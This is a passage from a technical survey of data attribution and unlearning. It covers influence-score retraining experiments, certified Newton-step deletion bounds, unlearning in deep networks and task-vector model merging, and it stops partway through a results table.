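Filtering slightly reduced accuracy on facts with at least ten supporting sentences, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the main corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia contained both entities. K-FAC came close. Keyword search did worse than the best influence method when it used the contrast between answers, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the countries' names to search for. It improved substantially when it used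 the correct sentence alone.

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. The researchers attribute these fragments to gradient scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

The removed sentences also may not have been responsible for all the facts in the test. On Wikipedia, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the reverse was true for 158. The researchers attribute some of these reversals to side effects. For example, removing "Warsaw" eliminates a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But each comparison used only one pair of training runs, with the data in different orders, so some of the 261 facts may have been lost by chance. The same problem affects reflexives at the smallest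 corpus size, where 276 pairs were counted as learned from the removed text but 312 changed in the opposite direction.

### Three explanations of a miss

A method may fail to rank the removed sentences highly because a poor curvature estimate gave it the wrong derivative, or because the effect of removing text is too nonlinear for a linear approximation. The model may also have learned from many texts, including many without the chosen property. In that case, the scores could be correct, and it would be a mistake to expect the removed sentences to rank highly.

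Exact scores can produce a miss of the third kind. Suppose 500 sentences with reflexives each raise the log-probability of a correct answer by 0.002, and ten other sentences each raise it by 0.003. The ten others take the top ten places, so the method finds none of the sentences with reflexives. But if the effects are additive, removing all 500 sentences with reflexives would lower the log-probability by 1, compared with 0.03 for removing the top ten.

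The filtering experiment provides evidence mainly about curvature. K-FAC and GradSim used the same gradients, but K-FAC did better on every grammar pattern, so the treatment of curvature matters. In a smaller comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, but both treat weight matrices as independent, so they could share the same error. The researchers never removed the texts that the methods ranked highest, so the experiment does not show whether the remaining misses come from poor curvature estimates, nonlinearity or learning from other texts.

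### Retraining without the highest-scoring text

For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues scored every training sentence with EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the pattern, and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same initial weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

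Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than the control did for every pattern in each of five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by 0.3. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less.

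This is good evidence that models learn grammar partly from sentences without the pattern, and that influence scores can find those sentences. Sentences with the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, and the median share was under 6%. A method may therefore be working correctly even if it ranks many sentences without the pattern highly.

Some of this evidence is more direct than the filters' labels suggest. For agreement between words like "those" and a plural noun, a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect because "products" was not on the benchmark's word list. The largest drops also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned. On one, accuracy was 31% before any removal, below the 50% expected by chance. For such patterns, the removal may have changed the models' preferences about the test's sentence templates more than their knowledge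 of grammar.

The experiment required 270 retrained models and showed that the rankings were useful. It did not test whether the scores predict the size of each drop, since a method could choose the right 60,000 sentences and still underestimate their combined effect tenfold. The experiment therefore cannot separate curvature errors from nonlinearity.

### Separating a poor derivative from nonlinearity

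Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source library for data attribution, provide a comparison that can separate them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. They then measured each method's LDS on 50 test texts:

| Method | How it estimates the derivative | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
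| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant in each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final weights and approximate curvature | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final weights, with a cruder curvature estimate and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

All four methods extrapolate linearly, so MAGIC's nearly perfect score again suggests that the other methods score low mainly because their derivatives are inaccurate. Their handling of curvature explains only part of this inaccuracy, since EK-FAC and TrackStar also don't account for how the model reached its final weights. The setup follows Ilyas and Engstrom's, so it probably favors MAGIC for the same reasons their tests did.

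Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, many of them about biology. When they retrained without the 10% of tokens that scored highest for biosecurity questions, the loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. Like the grammar experiment, this shows that the ranking was useful but doesn't test whether MAGIC correctly predicted the size of the effect.

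Both MAGIC tests involved fine-tuning, and the good linear fit may not extend to pretraining, where the weights move much further. The small models of Dai and colleagues would be practical for checking this. Dai and colleagues combined all the test sentences for a pattern into a single loss, so MAGIC would need only one calculation per pattern, which would take roughly three to five days on one processor. The retrained models already exist, so researchers could compare the predicted drops with the measured ones. If MAGIC's exact derivatives predicted the drops well and EK-FAC did not, the problem would be EK-FAC's estimate of the derivative. If both failed, nonlinearity would be the likelier cause.

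## Deleting data with a Newton step, once and repeatedly

Influence scores predict how a model would change without certain training data, and approximate unlearning tries to make that change. The main motive is legal, because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that companies erase their data. Retraining a large model after every request takes too much computation.

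The standard deletion method takes one Newton step on the remaining data and adds random noise. Guo and colleagues developed it for linear models such as logistic regression. At the end of training, the summed gradient over all the data is zero, so the sum over the remaining data is minus the sum over the deleted data. If n examples remain and H is the Hessian of their average loss, the step is therefore H⁻¹ times the sum of the deleted examples' gradients, divided by n. Because H leaves out the deleted data, the step is usually more accurate than an influence estimate when a large group of examples is deleted.

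### What a certificate guarantees

A small error in the weights can still reveal a deleted example. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which each training example has its own weight, which stays at zero if the example is missing. Suppose an unlearning step shrinks one such weight from 7 to 0.001. The model now predicts almost exactly what a retrained model would, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was in the training data. Random noise much larger than 0.001 hides the difference.

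A certificate states how well the noise hides it. For every set S of possible models, an (ε, δ) certificate requires

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, an observer who starts with even odds on whether a model came from unlearning or retraining can never become more than 52% sure when ε is 0.1, or 73% sure when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, which is hardly a guarantee.

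Guo and colleagues added the noise to the training loss, so the model already contains it when someone requests a deletion. In 2021, Ayush Sekhari and co-workers instead added Gaussian noise after the Newton step, and compared the result with a retrained model that has the same kind of noise. With enough noise, any update can be certified, even one that leaves the model unchanged, so a good method is one that needs little noise.

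Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that a certificate does not necessarily protect the people whose data remain in the training set. Someone with both the old and new models may also be able to recover information by comparing them.

### How far one step can miss

The noise has to cover the distance between the result of the Newton step and the true minimum on the remaining data. Following Sekhari's analysis, Heinzler and colleagues prove that this distance is at most

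m²L²M / (2n²λ³)

where

- m is the number of deleted examples and n the number that remain
- L is the greatest length that the gradient of one example's loss can have
- M limits how fast the Hessian changes as the weights move
- λ is the smallest curvature of the average loss on the remaining data, in any direction and at any allowed weights (in earlier sections, λ was the strength of damping).

A loss with λ above zero is strongly convex. The proof has three steps:

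1. The deleted examples' gradients add up to at most mL. Dividing by n and by the smallest curvature shows that deletion moves the minimum by at most mL/(nλ).
2. Over that distance, the gradient predicted from the Hessian is wrong by at most M/2 times the distance squared.
3. A leftover gradient of a given length puts the weights at most 1/λ times that length from the true minimum. Combining the three steps gives the bound.

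With L and M equal to 1 and n equal to 10,000, the bounds are:

| λ | Examples deleted | Farthest the minimum can move | Largest error after the Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 50 |

Deleting ten times as many examples multiplies the error bound by 100, and cutting λ tenfold multiplies it by 1,000. In the last two rows, the bound on the error after the step is larger than the distance the minimum can move. The step may still be accurate there, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it is better than leaving the model unchanged.

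For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation on each weight must be the error bound times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is 4.84 times the bound, or 0.0024 per weight in the first row. Without the Newton step, the bound would be the full 0.01, and the noise would be 20 times larger.

*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) calculates how the noise affects accuracy. Leaving out constants, a model retrained after m deletions has an expected loss about 1/n + (m/n)² above the best possible, where n is now the size of the original dataset. Newton unlearning adds d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴), where d is the number of weights. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 weights and ε at 1, deleting 10 examples adds about 0.000001, which is negligible beside the 0.0001 from retraining. Deleting 100 adds about 0.01, far more than the 0.0002 from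 retraining.

The noise also depends on how λ is chosen. Developers often use a worst-case value, the curvature that weight decay guarantees for any dataset. Heinzler and colleagues show that they can instead use the actual curvature on the remaining data, because certified unlearning has to hide only the deleted data. If weight decay guarantees a curvature of 0.01 but the actual curvature is 0.1, the noise can be 1,000 times smaller. In their tests on compressed MNIST images with weak weight decay, worst-case noise made a logistic regression model's predictions almost random, while noise based on the measured curvature gave accuracy close to that of a retrained model.

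### Models with as many weights as examples

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these assumptions fail when a model has about as many weights as training examples. For regularized regression in this setting, keeping each example's curvature bounded forces the guaranteed λ to shrink in proportion to 1/n. If L and M stay fixed, the bound above grows with n instead of shrinking.

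Two analyses avoid the problem with statistical assumptions about the data, but they differ on how many Newton steps are needed. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), one step is not enough even for a single deletion. For m deletions from n examples, the noise scale needed is about √(m³/n) after one step and m³/n after two, because each further step roughly squares the error. With one deletion and 10,000 examples, those values are 0.01 and 0.0001. Pandey and colleagues prove that one step is enough if the number of deletions grows more slowly than the fourth root of n.

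They attribute the disagreement to the earlier analysis's stricter type of certificate, which suits Gaussian noise badly. Guo and colleagues propose two noise distributions. The one for a certificate with δ = 0 produces noise vectors with an average length of d times the error bound divided by ε. The other is Gaussian, and needs a length of only about 4.9√d times the error bound divided by ε if δ is 0.00001. In a model with 10,000 weights, the stricter certificate therefore requires about 20 times as much noise, and a second Newton step can make up for this by shrinking the error.

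### Certificates for deep networks

The bound does not apply to deep networks because their losses are not strongly convex. These losses have flat directions, as the two-weight network's loss does, and usually directions of negative curvature too. The bound is infinite when λ is zero, and the proof fails when λ is negative.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the proof with two additions. They add damping of strength ρ to the Hessian, and they keep the length of the whole weight vector below a limit C during training. If h is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the trained weights, the distance between the updated weights and the retrained ones is then at most

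2C(MC + ρ) / (ρ + h)

The theorem requires ρ to exceed the largest absolute curvature of the loss. The damped step is therefore less than half as long as an undamped Newton step, even in the direction of greatest curvature. In a direction where the curvature is ρ/100, it is about a hundredth as long. The update is then more like a small gradient step than a jump to a predicted minimum.

The bound is also very weak. Two weight vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart, so leaving the original model unchanged already gives an error of at most 2C. When h is zero or negative, as it normally is in a deep network, the formula never gives a bound below 2C. The theorem then guarantees no smaller an error with the update than without it, and the certificate depends entirely on the noise.

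That noise would be enormous compared with the weights. Suppose C is 10 and the network has a million weights, so a typical weight is no larger than about 0.01. The error bound is then at least 20. The noise formula given earlier holds only for ε up to 1. Under another formula that Heinzler and colleagues use, which covers larger values, ε would be about two million even if the noise on each weight were as large as the weight itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ε below 1 is sometimes hard to achieve for deep networks, and they describe the certification budget in their experiments as relatively loose. The updates may still be good, but the evidence for that has to come from comparisons with retrained models.

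### Deleting examples that resemble one another

Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that Newton unlearning assumes the deleted examples are a random sample, whereas real requests may come mostly from one country or concern one topic. The error bound for strongly convex losses doesn't need this assumption, since it holds for any m deleted examples, but biased deletions like these bring the actual error closer to the worst case.

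At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so those of a random sample largely cancel. The sum of 100 random examples' gradients might be about 10 times as long as a single gradient, while the sum for 100 near-identical examples would be about 100 times as long. Deleting the similar examples then moves the minimum ten times as far, and the Newton step's error can be 100 times as large.

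Guo and Cao tested this by deleting about 8,000 training images, mostly from a few chosen classes. They compared the single damped step of Zhang and colleagues with a method of their own that takes up to ten Newton steps and limits the length of each. After each step, the method compares the actual fall in the loss with the fall that the quadratic approximation predicted. If the actual fall is less than a tenth of the prediction, the method rejects the step and halves the limit. If it is at least nine-tenths, the method doubles the limit. The table gives the F1 score, which for these tasks is the same as accuracy:

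| Data and network | Method | Retrained | Unlearned | Gap (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | One damped step | 96.8% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 14 s |
| MNIST, three-layer network | Several limited steps | 96.0% | 94.7% | 1.4 | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | One damped step | 78.4% | 69.2% | 9.3 | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | Several limited steps | 76.8% | 73.6% | 3.2 | 158 s |

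On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gaps for a ResNet-18 were 11.2 points with the single step and 4.1 with repeated steps. The repeated steps clearly helped, but the gaps include both Taylor error and the damage from the added noise, which is larger for the single step because its error bound is looser. The retrained models for CIFAR-10 also differ by 1.6 points between the two methods, which may account for some of the difference between the gaps there.

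Guo and Cao also ran membership inference attacks, which try to distinguish deleted images from images never used in training. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the attack was 53% accurate for the single step and 54% for the repeated steps, but 56% for models retrained without the deleted images. The attack was probably detecting the unusual mix of classes among the deleted images, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well either method removed them.

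The new method's proof adds the damping to the loss as weight decay and bounds the distance to the minimum of that damped loss. On CIFAR-10, Guo and Cao list a weight decay of 20 for the certificate and 0.0005 for training, so the guarantee probably applies to a very different model from the retrained one.

### Larger models without certificates

Unlearning methods for language models often use neither the Hessian nor the certificate; some subtract a task vector, for example. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) take many short steps based on gradients alone. Each step can be at most R long and must, according to the linear approximation, raise the loss on the deleted data by at least Q. Among the steps that meet these conditions, the method picks the one that raises the loss on the remaining data least.

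A closed-form formula gives this step and shows when raising the loss on the remaining data is unavoidable. Suppose both gradients have length 1, R is 0.1 and Q is 0.05. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is above 0.87, the deleted and remaining data are so similar that every permitted step raises the loss on both.

Recomputing the gradients after every short step keeps the Taylor error small. But the method is designed to raise the loss on the deleted data, which is a different goal from matching a retrained model. A retrained language model may still predict a deleted text well because it learned the same facts and phrases from other texts. Success at raising the loss therefore doesn't show that a linear approximation can predict the outcome of retraining.

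Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use influence functions in *When unlearning is free* to find examples that need no unlearning because they barely affected the model. They prove that, for losses with an invertible Hessian, the relative error of the influence estimate usually shrinks at least proportionally as the share of data deleted shrinks, as in the earlier example of a mean.

On image and language tasks, skipping low-influence examples cut unlearning time by up to about half, with privacy and accuracy comparable to unlearning the full set. But duplicates could be a problem for this approach. If a text appears 100 times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so every copy may have a low score. If someone then asked for all 100 to be deleted, the method would skip them and the model would still reproduce the text.

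### Many deletions in a row

Deletion requests usually arrive over time, and each update starts from the result of the one before. Handling requests one at a time can be more accurate than handling them in a single batch. With λ at 0.1 in the earlier example, the error bound for one deletion is 0.000005. In Guo and colleagues' argument, the worst-case errors add up, so 100 separate deletions have a bound of 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for deleting all 100 at once. But noise chosen before training covers only a fixed total error, so the model needs retraining when the accumulated bound reaches that total.

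Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that the errors need not add up in this way. Their result covers regularized generalized linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs; logistic regression with weight decay is one example. The result holds when the number of weights is proportional to the number of examples, and the deletions can eventually remove a fixed fraction of the data.

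The errors stay bounded because each Newton step also corrects most of the error left by earlier ones. Suppose each deletion moves the minimum by 0.1, and a Newton step from a distance s ends within s²/2 of the minimum. The first deletion leaves an error of at most 0.005. The second starts at most 0.105 from the new minimum and leaves an error of at most about 0.0055. The error never exceeds about 0.0056, however many deletions follow.

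This works only if the developer keeps a private copy of the model without noise. If a privacy rule lets the developer keep only the published model, the next update must start from noisy weights. With noise of length 0.3 in the same example, the next deletion starts up to 0.4 from the minimum, and one step can leave an error of 0.08. Hiding that larger error takes more noise, which puts the following update even farther from its minimum. A second Newton step prevents this buildup by cutting the error from 0.08 to about 0.003.

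The certificate can cover each published model separately or the whole sequence of them. An observer who collects every version can combine them to average out some of the noise, so covering a sequence of T models takes about √T times as much noise for the same error. Together, the two choices determine how many steps each deletion needs (constants and logarithmic factors left out):

| Model kept for the next deletion | What the certificate covers | Newton steps | Error before noise | Noise per weight |
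|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy without noise | Each published model | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Private copy without noise | The whole sequence | 2 | 1/n | √T/n |
| Published model only | Each published model | 2 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Published model only | The whole sequence | 3 | 1/n | √T/n |

Shang and colleagues also prove that, with these noise levels and error limits, fewer steps would not be enough in the worst case. The algorithm checks the gradient after every step, and if the gradient is still too large after the last permitted step, it finishes with ordinary gradient descent.

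One experiment deleted 300 of 1,200 examples from a logistic regression model with 300 weights, keeping only the published model and certifying the whole sequence of deletions. At the last deletion, the update started at an average distance of about 2.8 from the retrained weights. Most of that distance came from the noise in the previous model, which has a length of about 2.6 by the paper's formula. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 0.12, and the final distance was about 0.00002. In a harder test with 3,000 deletions, 14 needed gradient descent after the third Newton step. The method still took less than a hundredth of the computation that gradient descent alone required.

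The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed and that the order of deletions does not depend on the published models. The second assumption may fail in practice, because people may request deletion after seeing what a model reveals about them.

More Newton steps alone would not extend the result to deep networks. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so taking Newton steps on the remaining data is a way of retraining, and the theorem shows that three steps from the previous model are enough. In a deep network, repeated steps can at best reach a minimum near the old weights. They would reduce the Taylor error but leave the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues measured between continued training and training from scratch.

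## Adding and subtracting the weight changes of fine-tuned models

Some unlearning methods subtract a task vector, τ = θ* − θ₀, where θ₀ are the pretrained weights and θ* are the fine-tuned weights. Computing τ requires only these two sets of weights, not gradients, a Hessian or the training data.

In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and co-workers found that adding several task vectors to a pretrained model could improve it on all of those tasks at once. Subtracting a task's vector lowered the model's accuracy on that task and had little effect on others. They called these operations task arithmetic. When four tasks formed an analogy, with A related to B as C is to D, combining the vectors of three of them could improve the model on the fourth without any data from the fourth.

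Most later studies use their benchmark of eight image-classification tasks, such as recognizing car models, traffic signs, textures and handwritten digits. The pretrained model is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. The addition test uses the weights θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τ₈), with a single coefficient α chosen for the best average accuracy. The subtraction test uses θ₀ − ατ, with α chosen so that the model keeps at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

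*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated both tests. In ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model tested, adding the eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Subtracting one vector lowered accuracy on its task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%.

### Interference in an exactly linear model

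Even if a network is exactly linear in its weights, adding a second task vector τ₂ changes the output on an input x from the first task by J(x)τ₂. The merged model matches the model fine-tuned on the first task only if J(x)τ₂ is zero for every input of that task.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has the single input (1, 0) and task B the single input (0.6, 0.8), both with a target of 1. Gradient descent gives the task vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (1.6, 0.8), produces an output of 1.6 on both tasks. Multiplying the sum by a coefficient of 0.625 would correct both outputs. But if the sum also included the task vector of a third task that depended only on its own separate weight, the same coefficient would reduce that task's output from 1 to 0.625.

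According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition relies on different tasks occupying nearly perpendicular directions in weight space. But a second task vector can be perpendicular to the first and still change the model's outputs on the first task. In the same two-weight model, suppose the first task has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 1 and −1, so its vector is (1, −1). A second task vector of (1, 1) is perpendicular to it, but adding it changes the outputs on the first task from 1 and −1 to 2 and 0. To leave those outputs unchanged, the second vector has to be perpendicular to the gradient on each input, and the first task vector is only one combination of those gradients.

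In a nonlinear network, curvature adds to the interference. If Q(x) is the table of second derivatives of the output on x, adding τ₂ to a model that already contains τ₁ changes the output by approximately

J(x)τ₂ + ½τ₂ᵀQ(x)τ₂ + τ₁ᵀQ(x)τ₂

The last term depends on both vectors, so testing each vector alone cannot reveal it. Scaling both vectors by α multiplies the Jacobian term by α and the Q terms by α². A small α therefore makes the merged model behave more linearly, but it also weakens each vector's effect.

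Because of curvature, subtracting a fine-tuning weight change from the original weights also doesn't change the output by an equal and opposite amount. Suppose the network f = w₁·w₂ starts with both weights at 1, and fine-tuning raises its output from 1 to 2 by adding about 0.41 to each weight. Subtracting 0.41 from each original weight instead lowers the output to about 0.34, a decrease of only 0.66.

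### Linear and ordinary task vectors compared

Earlier studies had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning barely leaves the region where the network is linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting the task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning into the linear formula, as in the tests of kernel behavior in language models. On single tasks, the linear formula was much less accurate than the real network for every size of CLIP model. They then used the formula to add and subtract the same vectors, choosing α separately for each version. They also trained the linear copy itself and used the resulting vectors in the linear formula:

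| Model | Version | Eight vectors added: accuracy | Eight vectors added: relative accuracy | One vector subtracted: its task | One vector subtracted: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Pretrained | 48.4% | – | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary vectors in linear formula | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | Linear copy trained directly | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 60.8% |
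| ViT-L/14 | Pretrained | 64.4% | – | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 85.1% | 88.8% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary vectors in linear formula | 75.2% | 90.0% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear copy trained directly | 88.5% | 93.5% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

Relative accuracy compares the merged model with models fine-tuned in the same way on one task each.

With ordinary task vectors, the linear formula recovered only 38% of the improvement from addition in ViT-B/32 and 52% in ViT-L/14. Linearity therefore can't fully explain the improvement, much of which came from the nonlinear part of the network. But the linear formula had higher relative accuracy, and subtracting a task vector lowered accuracy on the chosen task more than in the original network. The tasks interfered less with one another under the linear formula, even though it performed each of them worse.

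Training the linear copy directly recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and kept the lower interference between tasks. When weight changes were added together, these models beat ordinary fine-tuned ones by 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points, with the smallest advantage in the largest model. The linear copies are still somewhat less accurate on single tasks. In later experiments on ViT-B/32, ordinary models fine-tuned on one task averaged 90.9% accuracy, compared with about 88% for the linear ones, a figure calculated by dividing their merged accuracy by their relative accuracy.

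The merged model also has to stay in linear form. Its output is f(θ₀, x) + J(x)Στ, which takes more computation to evaluate than the ordinary network's output. Adding the same vectors to the weights of the ordinary network would reintroduce the curvature terms.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute successful task arithmetic to weight disentanglement. A network has this property for a set of tasks if its output splits into separate parts:

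f(θ₀ + Σαₜτₜ, x) = g₀(x) + Σgₜ(x, αₜτₜ)

Each gₜ depends only on its own task vector and is zero on inputs outside its task, while g₀ is zero on inputs from any of the tasks. So on an input from task t, the merged model gives the same output as the pretrained model with only that task's vector added. On inputs from none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the pretrained model.

Weight changes from two tasks can add without interference even when the network isn't linear in its weights. For example, a network could output w₁·w₂ on the inputs of one task and w₃·w₄ on those of another. Fine-tuning on each task changes a separate pair of weights, so neither change affects the other task. The linear formula would still be inaccurate for the effect of each change.

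To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the disentanglement error of two tasks:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁(merged prediction ≠ prediction with α₁τ₁ only) + P₂(merged prediction ≠ prediction with α₂τ₂ only)

P₁ and P₂ are probabilities over the inputs of each task. If adding the other task's vector changes 10% of the predictions on the first task and 5% on the second, the error is 0.15. The measure doesn't test whether the predictions are correct, and it misses interference that changes scores without changing the predicted class.

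In ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. The region of low error was larger for the linear formula. This is consistent with the accuracy results and helps explain why the best coefficient is usually below 1.

The definition is equivalent to saying that task arithmetic works perfectly, so it doesn't explain why a given network has the property. For a linear copy, the kernel offers a partial explanation. If the kernel values between the training examples and inputs from other tasks are close to zero, the new vector barely changes the copy's outputs on those inputs.

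Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this separation in ViT-B/32 after training on aerial images. The kernel's eigenfunctions, the patterns from which the linear copy builds its output, were much stronger on aerial images than on photographs of cars. The team proved that such localized patterns are sufficient for task arithmetic in a kernel model. The patterns don't always need to be localized, because patterns that extend to other tasks can cancel out on those tasks.

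The strongest evidence that linearity is not enough comes from networks with random initial weights. Linear copies of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned from such weights reached 27.8% on single tasks, but adding their vectors gave 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. Ordinary copies reached 48.5% on single tasks and 5.5% after addition. Since the linear copies have no Taylor error, their vectors must have interfered through the Jacobian. CLIP's pretraining apparently separates the tasks, though the experiment does not show how.

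*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found additive behavior in the network's internal features. It compared a model containing two task vectors with two models containing one each. With a coefficient of 0.4, the merged model's features in the last five blocks were close to a combination of the other two models' features. But additive features can still interfere, as the outputs did in the two-weight linear example.

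### Why a task vector can equal a gradient

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of addition to training rather than to the shape of the network's function. It analyzes full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all of a task's data, so one epoch is one step. Let Lₜ be the loss on task t and η the step size.

1. One epoch on task t gives the task vector τₜ = −η∇Lₜ(θ₀).
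2. Adding all the vectors with coefficient α gives the weights θ₀ − αηΣ∇Lₜ(θ₀).
3. One step of size αη on the sum of the losses leads to the same weights.

After one epoch, merging is therefore identical to training on all the tasks together, however nonlinear the network is. The two procedures separate at the next step because they compute their gradients at different weights. Let gₜ and Hₜ be the gradient and Hessian of Lₜ at θ₀. To second order in η, the weights after two steps are:

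- θ₀ − 2αηΣgₜ + αη²ΣHₜgₜ for separate fine-tuning followed by addition
- θ₀ − 2αηΣgₜ + α²η²(ΣHₜ)(Σgₜ) for joint training

The difference is αη²ΣHₜ(gₜ − αG), where G is the sum of all the tasks' gradients. Each task's Hessian Hₜ multiplies the gap between that task's gradient gₜ and the scaled joint gradient αG. The printed theorem gives this term the opposite sign and omits one factor of α, but its term is also of order η².

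The gap between merging and joint training can become large even when the network is linear. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, two tasks both have the loss ½(w − 1)², the step size is 0.1 and the coefficient α is 1. After one step, merging and joint training both give 0.2. After two steps, merging gives 0.38 and joint training gives 0.36. After 50 steps, joint training has reached 1, the best value for both tasks, while merging has reached 1.99. Each task vector already contains the full change, so adding both counts it twice. Setting α to 0.5 removes the error here because the tasks are identical.

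The paper's bound is second order in the step size η, but this is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. For k steps, the bound contains the factor η²k(k − 1)/2. Halving η normally means taking twice as many steps to train equally far, which leaves this factor almost unchanged. The bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks if α stays fixed.

The explicit bound for feed-forward networks has a more serious problem. For smooth activation functions, it is proportional to the activation's largest second derivative, so it would be zero for logistic regression, which has no activation function but does have a curved cross-entropy loss. The one-step result and the small-η expansion do not depend on this bound.

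### Merging after one epoch or after convergence

On seven image tasks, Zhou and colleagues merged models fine-tuned for one epoch and, separately, models trained to convergence. The merged models had similar accuracy, even though the converged models were better at their own tasks. Gradients were largest in the first epoch, and the gradients of the first five epochs pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Training to convergence therefore mostly moved the weights further in the direction of the first epoch.

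This supports early merging but only partly supports the gradient explanation. An epoch of ordinary training on 50,000 images in batches of 128 has 391 steps, whereas the exact result covers only one step. Models trained for one epoch are also closer to the pretrained weights than fully trained models are, which reduces curvature terms whether or not their task vectors resemble gradients. Researchers could separate the two explanations by shortening the task vectors from full training to the length of the one-epoch vectors and comparing the merged models.

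Merging repeatedly also helps. An earlier method by some of the same researchers works in rounds, each of which fine-tunes briefly on every task, adds the vectors, and starts the next round from the merged model. With the total amount of fine-tuning fixed, merging more often gave better results. Repeated merging resembles joint training more closely than one large addition does, because each round recomputes the gradients at the new weights.

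In his thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) uses the gradient view to explain another property of task vectors. The gradient of a weight matrix often has low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of it, and task vectors inherit this structure. His method keeps the important directions for each task and reduces the overlap between tasks before adding the task vectors.

### Penalizing the effect on other tasks

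The condition J(x)τ₂ = 0 suggests a direct way to reduce interference: penalize the size of J(x)τ₂ during fine-tuning. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, turn this penalty into a calculation that doesn't need the other task's data. For a linear copy, the average squared effect of τ₂ on the first task's outputs is

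α²τ₂ᵀG₁τ₂

where G₁ is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the first task's inputs. This is the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error. The owner of the first dataset can compute it once and share it instead of the data. Porrello and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC and combine each layer's two small matrices across tasks, so the cost of the penalty doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

They tested the method on the eight image tasks and on six language tasks with T5-base, a small language model that reads one text and writes another:

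| Version | ViT-B/32, α = 1 | ViT-B/32, best α | ViT-L/14, α = 1 | ViT-L/14, best α | T5-base, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
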